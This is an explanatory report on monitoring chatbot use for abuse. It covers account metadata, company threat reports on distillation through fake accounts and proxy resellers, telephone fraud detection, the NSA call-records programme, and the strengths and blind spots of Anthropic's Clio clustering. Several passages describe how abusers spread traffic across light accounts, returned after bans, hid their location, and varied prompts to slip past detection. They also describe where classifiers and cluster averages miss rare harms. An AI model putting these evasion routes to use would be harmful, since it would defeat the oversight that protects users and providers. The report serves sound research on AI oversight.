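The studies also suggest that collecting metadata can harm people's privacy even when nobody reads their conversations. Chen surveyed eleven routing and cloud systems and found that at least six can record the model and the caller without storing any content. Two of them, OpenRouter and LiteLLM, do this by default. Every member of an organisation on OpenRouter can see which models the other members used, when, and at what cost. An employer could try to work out which staff often ask about their health, while the staff assume that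 switching off content logging protects them. The records may also outlast the text, since LiteLLM never deletes its spending logs by default. An overseer who collects finer timing or routing data to catch abusers also collects it on everyone else, and should have a reason for each field and a date for deleting it.

### Coordinated abuse in company threat reports

Account records have been most effective against networks. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and covert influence operations. The largest cases Anthropic has published involve fake accounts used to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic disclosed 16 million such exchanges in February 2026 and later attributed another 151 million between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba.

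At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A score based only on request rate might have caught those accounts, but it would have missed Moonshot's. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six requests per account per day. Xiaomi's campaign averaged about 13. Individually, these accounts were light users, and only the connections between them could show that they were part of a large operation.

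Anthropic says it uses metadata to find accounts that belong to proxy networks, which resell access to Claude where Anthropic doesn't offer it. It tries to trace a whole set of these accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. The table sorts the evidence in five cases by whether an overseer could have had it without any content being processed.

| Case | Signals in the account records | What it took content to find |
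|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek copying Claude, reported February 2026 | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, request metadata that led to specific researchers | Prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer |
| Alibaba copying Claude, May to July 2026 | Disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards, traffic that moved to a second pool of accounts after a ban | A fixed instruction in each request that made Claude write out its reasoning |
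| Moonshot relaying customers' requests, reported September 2026 | A proxy network of 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan | That the requests came from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model |
| Network of dating apps, April 2026 | Proxy networks and a fleet of throwaway organisations | AI personas with instructions never to admit they were automated |
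| Reseller used for virus research, reported September 2026 | A random email address created shortly before use, and logins through proxies shared with a banned account farm | A grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox |

In the dating case, a studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. The service advertised itself as fully human. Anthropic notes that the prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play app and that the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. An overseer reading one conversation might well have let it pass. The proxy accounts broke the rules regardless of how they were used, and Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often disrupt such accounts.

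The reseller case shows the opposite weakness. The reseller's records suggested that it was relaying messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. But those records could not show that one customer was drafting a proposal about how poxviruses disable the immune system.

Sometimes the text of a conversation reveals information that no payment record would contain. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose operators asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, and the reports revealed how they were thinking about their own security.

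The companies seldom report which clue came first, so it is hard to say how many of these cases began with account patterns. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as starting points. The published cases are also only the ones that somebody caught, so we can't calculate recall from them.

Banned users can also return through other accounts. Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic this way, and the operator of another platform, which served virus researchers, was back within days. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers obtain by about 90 to 99%. But the company has also changed how its models expose their reasoning and improved its content classifiers, so only part of the reduction can be due to account monitoring.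 The NSA, CISA and FBI want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records, because copiers spread their traffic over several of them. Some resellers automatically obscure the details of the users behind each request, which leaves providers with less to compare.

### The patient user and the faulty model

Anthropic's 2026 report includes a researcher outside the US who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The researcher connected through a rented US server and used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username, which are signs of someone hiding their location. A scientist doing the same work from a supported country, with a university address, would need neither, so the account would only look busy and regular. In two related cases about toxins, Anthropic banned the accounts for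 getting around its regional restrictions, but its biological safety classifier had done little to impede the research itself.

A private individual's account can look even more ordinary. A man might spend half an hour every evening asking a chatbot to help him find out where his former partner now lives. He has one account, pays with his own card and sends about 20 messages at nine o'clock. His anomaly score is close to zero, whether he is compared with his own history or with other subscribers. A threshold low enough to flag him would also flag most of the service's users.

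The woman who asked about sleeping tablets would also score close to zero. Anomaly scores are particularly bad at finding faults in the model because they compare accounts with each other. If a new version of a chatbot gives everyone worse advice and all conversations get longer, the median length rises too and no account stands out. The overseer can catch some of these faults by tracking the median itself and investigating jumps on the day of an update, but a wrong dose in an otherwise normal reply wouldn't move the median.

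## What telephone call records have caught and missed

Long before chatbots existed, phone companies caught a great deal of fraud by using metadata to flag accounts. The US government later searched the same kind of records for terrorists and learned almost nothing it didn't already know.

A basic call record contains the caller's number, the number called, the start time, the duration and perhaps a flag for a toll-free or operator-assisted call. It contains none of the words spoken. Phone companies keep these records to bill customers. In *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications*, Becker, Volinsky and Wilks (2009), who worked at AT&T, put the company's volume at billions of calls a day.

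A call record shows who was at the other end, which can suggest what the call was about, since people call a cancer clinic and a pizzeria for different reasons. A chatbot log has no equivalent field because the other party is always the same chatbot.

### Profiling each customer's habits

Mobile phones in the 1990s broadcast their identification numbers unencrypted. Thieves could clone a phone by copying its numbers into another phone, then make calls at the owner's expense. Fawcett and Provost (1997), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, built a cloning detector at the phone company NYNEX, using four months of call records from the New York area.

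Classifiers that judged each call separately could not catch many cloned accounts without raising far too many false alarms, because a call that is odd for one customer can be routine for another. Suppose half the customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves use each cloned phone in the other city. In the pooled records, a call from Los Angeles is no more likely to be fraudulent than one from New York, but it is very suspicious on a New Yorker's account.

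The detector therefore compares each customer with their own past. A program first searched 879 accounts, one at a time, for rules that separated the thief's calls from the owner's. One rule might be that calls made at night from the Bronx are usually fraudulent. Most rules fitted only one account, so the researchers kept 99 that recurred across accounts and together covered them all.

They then turned the rules into monitors, each of which learns a customer's normal level over 30 days without fraud. Suppose a customer makes an average of five minutes of night calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes. A day with 15 minutes of such calls scores:

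(15 − 5) ÷ 2 = 5

Someone who lives in the Bronx would have a higher average and score much lower for the same calls. The final detector adds up weighted scores from 11 monitors and raises an alarm if the day's total passes a threshold.

Fawcett and Provost tested it on sets of 5,000 account-days (an account-day is one day's calls on one account). They priced a false alarm at $5 for the analyst's time and missed fraud at 40 cents a minute.

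| Detector | Account-days classified correctly | Cost of errors when tuned for cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls or impossibly fast travel | 82% | $17,578 |
| Sudden rise in usage | 88% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen earlier methods combined | 90% | $6,557 |
| Fawcett and Provost's detector | 92% | $5,403 |

The detector cut the cost of fraud and false alarms by 70%, although its accuracy was only 92%, compared with 80% for doing nothing. The much simpler rule about rising usage achieved most of that saving. The researchers warn that this rule may look better than it is, because its false alarms fall on a company's best customers.

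Fraud was also unusually common in the test sets, at 20% of account-days by design, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in real traffic. When Fawcett and Provost varied the share of fraud, down to 1%, a detector with a fixed threshold cost more to run than one they retuned each time.

### Following the calling circle

An account that a fraudster opens under a false name has no honest past to compare it with, so AT&T's researchers looked at whom it called. In the method of Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky (2001), in *Communities of Interest*, each phone number has a calling circle, built from the numbers it exchanges most calls with. The system usually keeps the top nine in each direction and updates the strength of each link daily:

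new strength = 0.85 × old strength + 0.15 × today's calls

After 30 days, a call counts for less than 1% of its original weight, so the circle reflects roughly the last month.

A week after an account opened, the system counted how many numbers in the account's circle the company had already marked as fraudulent. Investigators looked into 105 new accounts. The more known fraud numbers an account had in its circle, the more likely they were to find fraud, although the pattern was noisy. We can't tell from these cases what share of all fraudulent accounts the system would catch, because they don't include the accounts that nobody investigated.

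Becker and colleagues describe one scheme that AT&T uncovered using the circles. Owners of adult chat lines posed as flower shops or candy stores to get toll-free numbers, left the bills unpaid, and started again under new names. Their callers moved with them, so AT&T could find the next line by watching whom those callers dialled. The callers had not necessarily done anything wrong, so a link to known fraud was a good reason to investigate an account but not to close it.

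The circles also helped to identify fraudsters who returned under new names, because changing a name was easier than changing friends. Cortes and colleagues compared each new account with a library of 1,000 recently closed ones, giving more weight to shared contacts that few other people called. Becker and colleagues report that such matching "drastically improved" the amount of fraud detected, but they give no figure. Chatbot providers face the same problem when banned users return, but they have no circles of friends to compare.

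Call records are still useful against fraud. *CallMine* (Cazzolato, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) reports finding fraudsters within hours in a dataset where human experts had needed more than ten months.

### Why fraud was a good target

Fraud was common, and mobile phone fraud alone cost the US industry hundreds of millions of dollars a year in the 1990s. Phone companies therefore had many cases to learn from and a clear reason to pay for fraud detection.

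Phone fraud changed calling patterns because a thief calls different people, from different places and at different hours, than the customer does. Some fraudsters kept their calls short to stay below a detection threshold, but they made money mainly from expensive international calls and had little to gain if they avoided those.

Finally, customers alerted the company to fraud it had missed by complaining about strange calls on their bills. The company credited their accounts, and Fawcett and Provost took their examples of fraud from those credits. At AT&T, the complaints gave a rough idea of how much fraud the system had overlooked. Investigators also reported their verdicts on some kinds of case at the end of each day, and the researchers used those verdicts to improve the detectors.

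This feedback had flaws. Staff usually credited every suspicious call within a range of dates without asking the customer about each one, so some legitimate calls were labelled as fraud. In early experiments at NYNEX, the learning program also found some surprisingly strong signs of fraud, such as a cell site number of zero, which appeared because the crediting process had erased the real number. The program had learned to recognise credited calls, and the researchers had to delete the affected records. An AI provider that trains a monitor on banned accounts could make the same mistake if banning an account alters its records.

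### The NSA's search for terrorists

The FBI also took an interest in calling circles, though its target was very different. According to Princeton CITP's *AT&T Explains Guilt by Association*, *The New York Times* found government documents in which the FBI asked phone companies for "communities of interest" analysis. Verizon replied that it had no such technology.

The National Security Agency (NSA) ran a much larger programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a law passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the NSA collected records of most Americans' calls, but not the content of the calls, under a court order that had to be renewed about every 90 days. The Board, an independent federal agency, received classified briefings and watched a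 demonstration of the system.

NSA analysts started from a seed, a phone number they suspected of links to terrorism. They looked up the numbers in contact with it, then those numbers' contacts, and then went one step further. If every number has 75 new contacts, three steps reach 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 numbers. The analysts used about 300 seeds in 2012.

EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) quotes the Board's conclusion that the programme "has not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots". The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not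 planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him without the records.

A majority of the Board wanted the programme to end. Rachel Brand, one of two members who disagreed, argued that its value might become clear only in a future emergency, when analysts had to trace a plotter's contacts quickly. Nobody can refute that argument by pointing to seven quiet years, but a phone company could settle a similar dispute about a fraud detector within a month by counting losses.

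Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 with the USA Freedom Act. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those within two steps of a number that a court had approved. The NSA still obtained 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, although the court approved only 11 targets in 2018.

The Board reviewed this second programme in its *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program Under the USA Freedom Act* (2020). From 2015 to 2019, the programme cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports, two of which contained information that the FBI did not already have. One led the FBI to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

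In 2018 the NSA began deleting every record it had received under the Act, because phone companies had sent it some records that it had no legal right to hold and it couldn't separate them from the rest. It suspended the programme in early 2019.

Like AT&T's calling circles, the NSA's method worked outwards from known offenders. But AT&T had thousands of recent fraud cases, and its investigators could usually find out whether a suspect account was fraudulent. The NSA had a few hundred seeds and almost no confirmed discoveries to learn from. A terrorist's calls to relatives also look like anyone else's. And the FBI could get a known suspect's records in other ways, such as by subpoena, so even an accurate result often added nothing.

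The two cases don't show which of these differences mattered most. They also had different standards of success. A fraud detector can miss a third of cases and still pay for itself, while the NSA could have justified its entire programme by preventing one major attack.

### What the records revealed about everyone else

The NSA programmes found few terrorists, but the records could still reveal a lot about ordinary people. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell measured how much in *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (*PNAS*, 2016). They used an Android app to collect phone logs from 823 volunteers. The logs covered about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages but didn't include their content.

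The researchers first tried to find out who owned the numbers. Automatic searches of Yelp, Google Places and Facebook identified about a third of them. The researchers identified 82% of a smaller sample with manual searches and a cheap commercial directory.

They then looked for revealing combinations of calls. One volunteer had long calls from a cardiology practice, short ones from a pharmacy, and calls to a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers inferred a heart condition. Another had called a gun dealer that specialises in semi-automatic rifles and the support line of a company that makes them. The researchers confirmed the heart condition and the rifle from public sources. A third volunteer had a long early-morning call with her sister and, two days later, began calling a family planning clinic.

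These examples were selected, so they show that call records can expose such facts but not how often an inference would be right. The volunteers were also Android owners with Facebook accounts, who may differ from phone users in general. By the study's estimate, a single seed could give the NSA access to the records of about 25,000 people under the two-step rule. That estimate doesn't depend on any sensitive inference.

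### Whether metadata deserves less protection

US law has long protected metadata less than content. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they knowingly give those numbers to the phone company. The government relied on that ruling to defend the NSA programme. The government could also argue that call records are less intrusive than recordings, which is true of almost any single call.

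Critics reply that the 1979 case concerned one robbery suspect's phone over a few days, not years of calls by most of the population. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board agreed that bulk records can reveal highly sensitive information when analysts have powerful tools. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the older rule, ruling that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, even though a phone company holds them.

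The computer scientist Edward Felten argued in a 2013 court declaration against the NSA programme that metadata may be more useful than speech for mass surveillance, because metadata comes in neat fields that a computer can easily sort and link, while speech is messy and expensive to analyse. This argument is much weaker now that language models can sort millions of conversations by content. A provider that can do this gains less from metadata than the NSA did.

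The case for giving metadata lighter protection is somewhat stronger for an ordinary chatbot than for a telephone. Most of the sensitive inferences in the *PNAS* study depended on knowing who was called, which a chatbot's metadata doesn't record. The woman who asked about sleeping tablets would leave a three-minute record with no pharmacy or surgeon in it. But an AI agent that books appointments and searches websites for its user may leave a list of the clinics, lawyers and banks it contacted. That list is at least as revealing as a phone bill, so an overseer should treat it more like content.

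### Three conditions, applied to AI

Experience with phone records suggests that metadata monitoring works best under three conditions. The harm should be frequent enough that real cases aren't lost among false flags. It should leave a behavioural trace, such as a change in timing, volume or connections. The overseer also needs a source of confirmed cases from outside the monitor, like the customers who disputed their bills. The table applies these conditions to AI harms, but its entries are judgements because providers publish few figures on how common each harm is.

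| Harm | Frequent? | Behavioural trace? | Source of confirmed cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of stolen accounts or payment cards | Yes | Yes, a sudden change in use | Yes, owners dispute the charges |
| Spam and scam networks | Yes | Yes, linked accounts | Partly, through complaints from victims and other companies |
| Copying a model through fake accounts | Yes, though by few operators | Yes, linked accounts and high total volume | Partly, through identity checks and technical evidence |
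| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Possibly | Possibly, longer and more frequent use | Rarely, unless the overseer asks users |
| Wrong medical advice | Possibly | No | Rarely, since users may not know |
| Help with biological weapons | No | Weak | Rarely |

Account theft is the closest match to phone cloning. A business whose access key has been stolen may receive a huge bill, and it will complain. An AI provider could copy the phone companies' approach to this problem almost unchanged.

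Fake accounts meet the first two conditions more clearly than the third. A company that copies Claude pays for its accounts or uses someone else's, and the lost research doesn't appear on anyone's bill. When an account holder fails an identity check, the provider learns that they couldn't prove who they were, but still doesn't know what they were doing. If the provider counts every failure as a confirmed case, its monitor may learn to flag people without the right documents.

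Emotional dependence might become easier to detect from metadata than it is now. A jump from 20 minutes of use a day to five hours is easy to see, but it could mean that someone has become dependent on the chatbot or that they have started writing a novel. A provider could ask a sample of heavy users, with their consent, how the chatbot affects their sleep and friendships, and check whether any pattern of use predicts their answers. Without a check like this, the provider would only be detecting heavy use.

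A customer who notices a call on her phone bill to a country where she knows nobody can report it, but a patient who believes a chatbot's wrong medical advice has no reason to. If the patient becomes ill, her doctor may never learn about the conversation.

Confirmed cases involving biological weapons are too rare for a provider to train a monitor on them, as a phone company would with fraud cases. Fraud researchers have also faced a shortage of examples, and *AI Approaches to Fraud Detection and Risk Management* (Fawcett, Haimowitz and colleagues, 1998) describes systems that learn only what legitimate behaviour looks like and flag departures from it. Such a system needs no examples of the harm, but when the harm is this rare, most of its flags will be false. The provider therefore needs signals from the content of conversations.

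## Sorting conversations by topic

If a model sorts conversations by topic, a provider can learn from their content without anyone reading them. The best-documented tool for this is Anthropic's Clio, which the company introduced in December 2024 and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Clio groups conversations with similar descriptions into clusters and names each cluster, so staff can look through a few thousand names instead of a million conversations.

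### How a conversation gets its topic

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. Staff can take it at random or narrow it with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a conversation relates to US politics. A small Claude model then answers a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, about each conversation. If the answers are numbers or multiple-choice options, Clio counts them.

Topics come from the model's answers to open-ended questions such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Each answer can be at most two sentences long and must leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. For the woman who asked about sleeping tablets, the answer might be "to check whether it is safe to combine a sedative with a painkiller after surgery". The model would have to leave out any brand name she had typed for either drug.

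That question covers only her request. One example in the model's instructions includes the AI's refusal, so the model may add what the chatbot did, but the instructions don't require it to. The model would probably write the same sentence about a patient whom the chatbot had correctly warned about the same two drugs.

A second model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, so each list works like a position on a map with 768 dimensions. Clio groups nearby positions with an algorithm called k-means. Staff choose the number of clusters, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres, assigns every sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its sentences, and repeats until little changes. It is looking for clusters that make this total small:

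total = sum, over all conversations, of (distance from the conversation's sentence to its cluster's centre)²

A few unusual conversations add very little to the total, so giving them their own cluster seldom reduces it much. The algorithm also has to assign every conversation to a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum without clear gaps, so some borders between clusters are arbitrary. They don't disclose the number of clusters, *k*, which can run into the thousands, because knowing it would help people work out how much coordinated activity could escape notice.

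A larger Claude model then receives 50 random sentences from each cluster and the 50 nearest sentences from outside it. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which should fit most of the cluster and distinguish it from nearby clusters.

In research runs, Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which presents an attack on Clio's privacy protections, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few. Claude also checks the remaining cluster names and descriptions, and Clio removes any that could identify someone.

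Finally, Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, grouping them under broader names and then grouping those names under even broader ones. A run on 100,000 conversations might have 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 100 in the middle and 10 at the top. The top labels can be so broad that they are nearly useless to an overseer. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the public WildChat collection, a question about metaphysics and a request for help with an overloaded graphics processor both ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

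All this is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of sorting 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

### How accurate the topics are

Clio's makers tested it on 19,476 conversations whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories by hand, such as financial planning, and Claude invented narrower subjects within each one and wrote the conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

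Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, in 18 categories. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's tendency to avoid such material explains part of the drop and also made the test conversations worse. Some categories also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. Still, a safety team should expect more mistakes on harmful subjects, which are the ones it cares about most.

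Both tests were probably easier than sorting real traffic, because Claude wrote each conversation to fit a known subject and Clio had the correct list of categories for the last step. When Clio generated its own top-level categories, it put a significant share of the geopolitics conversations under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", a category that an analyst looking for political material would be unlikely to open.

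The researchers also checked summaries of 200 real conversations by hand, half chosen at random and half from those flagged by Anthropic's safety systems. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. When a summary was inaccurate, it had usually left out some of the subjects in a long conversation, though the model tended to keep the more harmful requests. This helps a safety team only if the model recognises the harm, which it might not do when a request involves two common medicines.

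### Research runs and safety runs

Anthropic runs Clio under two sets of rules, and much of what is true of one doesn't hold for the other.

| | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Privacy check on names and descriptions | Yes | No |
| Results lead back to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who can see the results | Analysts and, in a 2026 pilot, outside researchers | A small number of authorised staff |
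| Conversations covered | Consumer accounts | Consumer accounts and some traffic from customers' own software |

The safety team needs these exceptions because a minimum cluster size could hide a small group of abusers, and the team can't investigate anyone if a cluster's name isn't linked to accounts. But the abuse Clio has caught comes from runs without the research rules, which are the basis for its reputation for privacy.

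An outside researcher who notices a suspicious cluster can't identify the users whose conversations are in it. When a research run turns up a cluster of conversations that break Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated data to its safety team, according to Anthropic (2026).

### What the safety runs caught

Safety runs revealed both the search-engine spam network and the coordinated sexual role-play described earlier. Anthropic found the spam network in late September 2024. In several cases, the accounts varied their prompts enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio still grouped the prompts because their meanings were similar. In another case, unusually high traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude without permission.

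Each time, Clio only identified the suspicious cluster, and authorised reviewers investigated the accounts before Anthropic removed them. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many suspicious clusters turned out to be harmless, so we can't calculate Clio's precision.

Anthropic has also used Clio when its staff didn't know what to look for. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so. They used the results to refine their safety measures and act against some accounts.

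Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations even loosely related to American politics. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led to further runs and some manual review. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. Clio helped enforce an existing rule, but the published account doesn't describe any unforeseen harm.

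Topic clusters are one of several tools Anthropic uses, and they help it measure how people use Claude across many conversations. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic also uses classifiers, which check for specific violations during a conversation and can change or stop Claude's response.

### Checking the safety classifiers

Clio can also help find mistakes in those classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 random conversations from late 2024 and had Claude score each one for concern, from 1 for a completely benign chat to 5 for something like an explicit threat of violence. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

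The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its square is about 0.5, so each measure accounts for roughly half of the variation in the other across clusters. The clusters where the two measures disagreed were more useful than the overall figure. Clusters with many flags but a low concern score suggested false alarms, as with the job seekers' résumés, while those with few flags but a high score suggested that the classifiers were missing something.

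The classifiers had flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages do not measure recall, because some conversations in each cluster may have broken no rule, and Claude may have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

The comparison also treats Claude's concern score as correct. This has some support, since the scores ranked the 200 hand-checked conversations much as human reviewers did (correlation 0.84). But Anthropic's classifiers are also Claude models, so if Claude doesn't recognise a kind of harm, both the concern score and the classifiers are likely to miss it, and the comparison will count that as agreement.

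### Twelve dangerous answers among 4,000

Averages cause a different problem. Suppose 4,000 conversations about medicines form one cluster, and in 12 of them the chatbot approved a dangerous combination. Claude gives those 12 a concern score of 5 and all the others a 1:

mean = (12 × 5 + 3,988 × 1) ÷ 4,000 = 1.012

An average of 1.012 would not lead anyone to investigate a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters with an average below 1.75 off their published chart to make it easier to read. This cluster would need 750 dangerous answers to appear on that chart.

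The cluster's name wouldn't help either. There is only about a 14% chance that the 50 randomly chosen sentences include any from the 12 conversations. Even if they did, the model is instructed to write a name that fits most of the sentences, rather than one or two.

A safety team could avoid the problem by counting the 5s instead of averaging. If Claude also gave a 5 to 1% of the harmless conversations by mistake, the team would have 52 conversations to open, 12 of them dangerous. One person could probably review those in a day.

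The 12 might not score 5, because the scale's examples mostly describe what users say, such as heated political arguments, thoughts of self-harm and threats. A polite question about tablets that gets a confident but wrong reply could easily score 1. The overseer would do better to ask directly whether the assistant approved a dangerous combination.

*Who's in Charge?* suggests that direct questions can measure quite rare problems. Its classifiers looked for three ways in which a conversation might weaken a user's control over their own life, and found severe cases of each at rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In a sample of 1.5 million, even the lower rate is about 150 conversations. Tamkin and colleagues' warning that Clio is no use for rare behaviour therefore applies mainly to clustering. An overseer who knows what to ask can count rare behaviour, as long as the model produces very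 few false positives.

Even with a better question, Clio cannot establish what a user intends. A man looking for an old friend and a man looking for a former partner who is hiding from him may type the same request, and under Clio's instructions, the model must assume neither good nor bad faith. Clio also cannot prove that a harm is absent. If a run produces no cluster about some kind of abuse, conversations about it may still exist but be too few to form a cluster, scattered among other clusters or badly summarised.

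### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

In 2026 three outside groups used Clio for their own research. Shao and colleagues at Stanford studied how people work with AI. The Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how much time coding agents save.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that, after trial runs on public conversations, the company ran each group's questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford each had their own sample from Claude's ordinary chat service. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and covered the time before and after a model release so that METR could compare the two models.

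The researchers were free to publish findings that Anthropic didn't like, but the company could review their work for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules. Its staff also looked at every open-ended cluster before release. Depending on the study, they altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters. The affected clusters held 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations.

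Anthropic says it left most misuse visible in the released data and cut the clusters that described how users had got around its safeguards, whereas Shao and colleagues write that the company removed conversations that didn't comply with its usage policies. Under either description, the data are likely to be least complete in the areas most useful for studying misuse.

Some of the early results are more reliable than others. Oxford found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, but Claude supplied both labels from the same transcript. If a warm reply makes Claude more likely to label the user as positive, some of the correlation comes from the labelling. METR had a better check on its labels. It asked Claude to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, and found that guesses of this kind correlated with known completion times from a study of developers.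 This correlation doesn't establish how much time the agents save, because guesses that were all double the true time would correlate just as well.

### How cluster labels mislead

Anthropic also wrote guidance to help the three groups interpret their results, and much of it is about labels that look more reliable than they are.

A model that has to answer a question about every conversation will give an answer even when the conversation doesn't contain one. Anthropic gives the invented example of asking how each user feels about running. Claude might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, if a researcher asks what the assistant did wrong, Claude will find fault even with a good conversation, and the clusters will overstate how often things go wrong.

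The remedy is to allow the answer "nothing notable" or to screen the conversations first. Before classifying what users thought of AI, the Stanford group screened its 249,834 conversations and kept only 17,004. Otherwise, Claude would have had to invent an attitude for the other 232,830. Scales can also distort answers. Shao and colleagues changed three of their scales from five points to six to remove the middle score, which the model tended to choose.

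An option like "not applicable" also changes what a percentage means. Anthropic's announcement of the pilot says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential work. The Stanford figure is 56%, but it excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to rate. As a share of all conversations, it is about 37%. The model was supposed to answer "not applicable" when a user simply asked a question and didn't want anything produced. The woman's question about her tablets could easily get that answer, and a study of high-stakes AI use would then leave her out.

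Cluster names tend to make conversations sound more harmful than they are. Under Claude's instructions, names that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred", and Claude is inclined to find problems anyway. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A safety team can open the conversations and dismiss a false alarm, but a researcher who has only the name may report a problem that hardly exists. Anthropic strongly advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is.

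Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, and small clusters may merge into larger ones. *RAILS* (2026), which proposes another way to sort customer-support messages, points out that k-means starts over on every run and has no lasting labels. If a cluster of medicine questions grows from 3,000 conversations in one week to 4,000 in the next, people may be asking more about medicines, or the boundary between that cluster and "recovering from surgery" may have moved.

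How much the clusters shift depends on the conversations. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) tested a different clustering method on several datasets and got very similar clusters each time on all but two. The conversations in those two could reasonably be sorted in more than one way. Insurance conversations, for example, could be sorted by type of task or type of business. An overseer who wants to follow a trend should therefore use fixed categories, as Anthropic recommends, and use open-ended clusters only to find out what each category contains.

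Clio also puts each conversation in only one cluster per question, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on its chat service cover several topics, or about 25,000 in a sample of 250,000. If the woman had spent twenty minutes planning meals for her recovery before she mentioned the tablets, Clio might have filed her conversation under cooking.

When Anthropic checked clusters by hand for the 2024 paper, roughly 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster, which is the only error rate the guidance gives. That figure applies to questions about topics, and Anthropic says nobody should cite the 2024 accuracy figures to support clusters about a user's feelings or Claude's behaviour. The company removed one Oxford question from the results because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. A less obvious mistake could have gone unnoticed.

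None of the three samples included Anthropic's Team or Enterprise accounts, or customers who connect their own software to Claude. Conversations in a hospital's app built on Claude would therefore be missing even if the hospital had no zero-retention contract.

Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, says in MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that no independent source can corroborate what companies report. She co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. The pilot partly addresses her objection because the researchers chose the questions. But Anthropic still drew the samples, supplied the model that answered the questions and decided what to release.

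## Summarising conversations and accounts for human review

Topic clusters describe groups of conversations, but a safety team also has to decide which individual accounts to investigate. Anthropic used hierarchical summarisation, or summaries of summaries, to make that decision when it first let Claude operate a computer. Sumers and colleagues described the steps in February 2025.

### From one exchange to a report on an account

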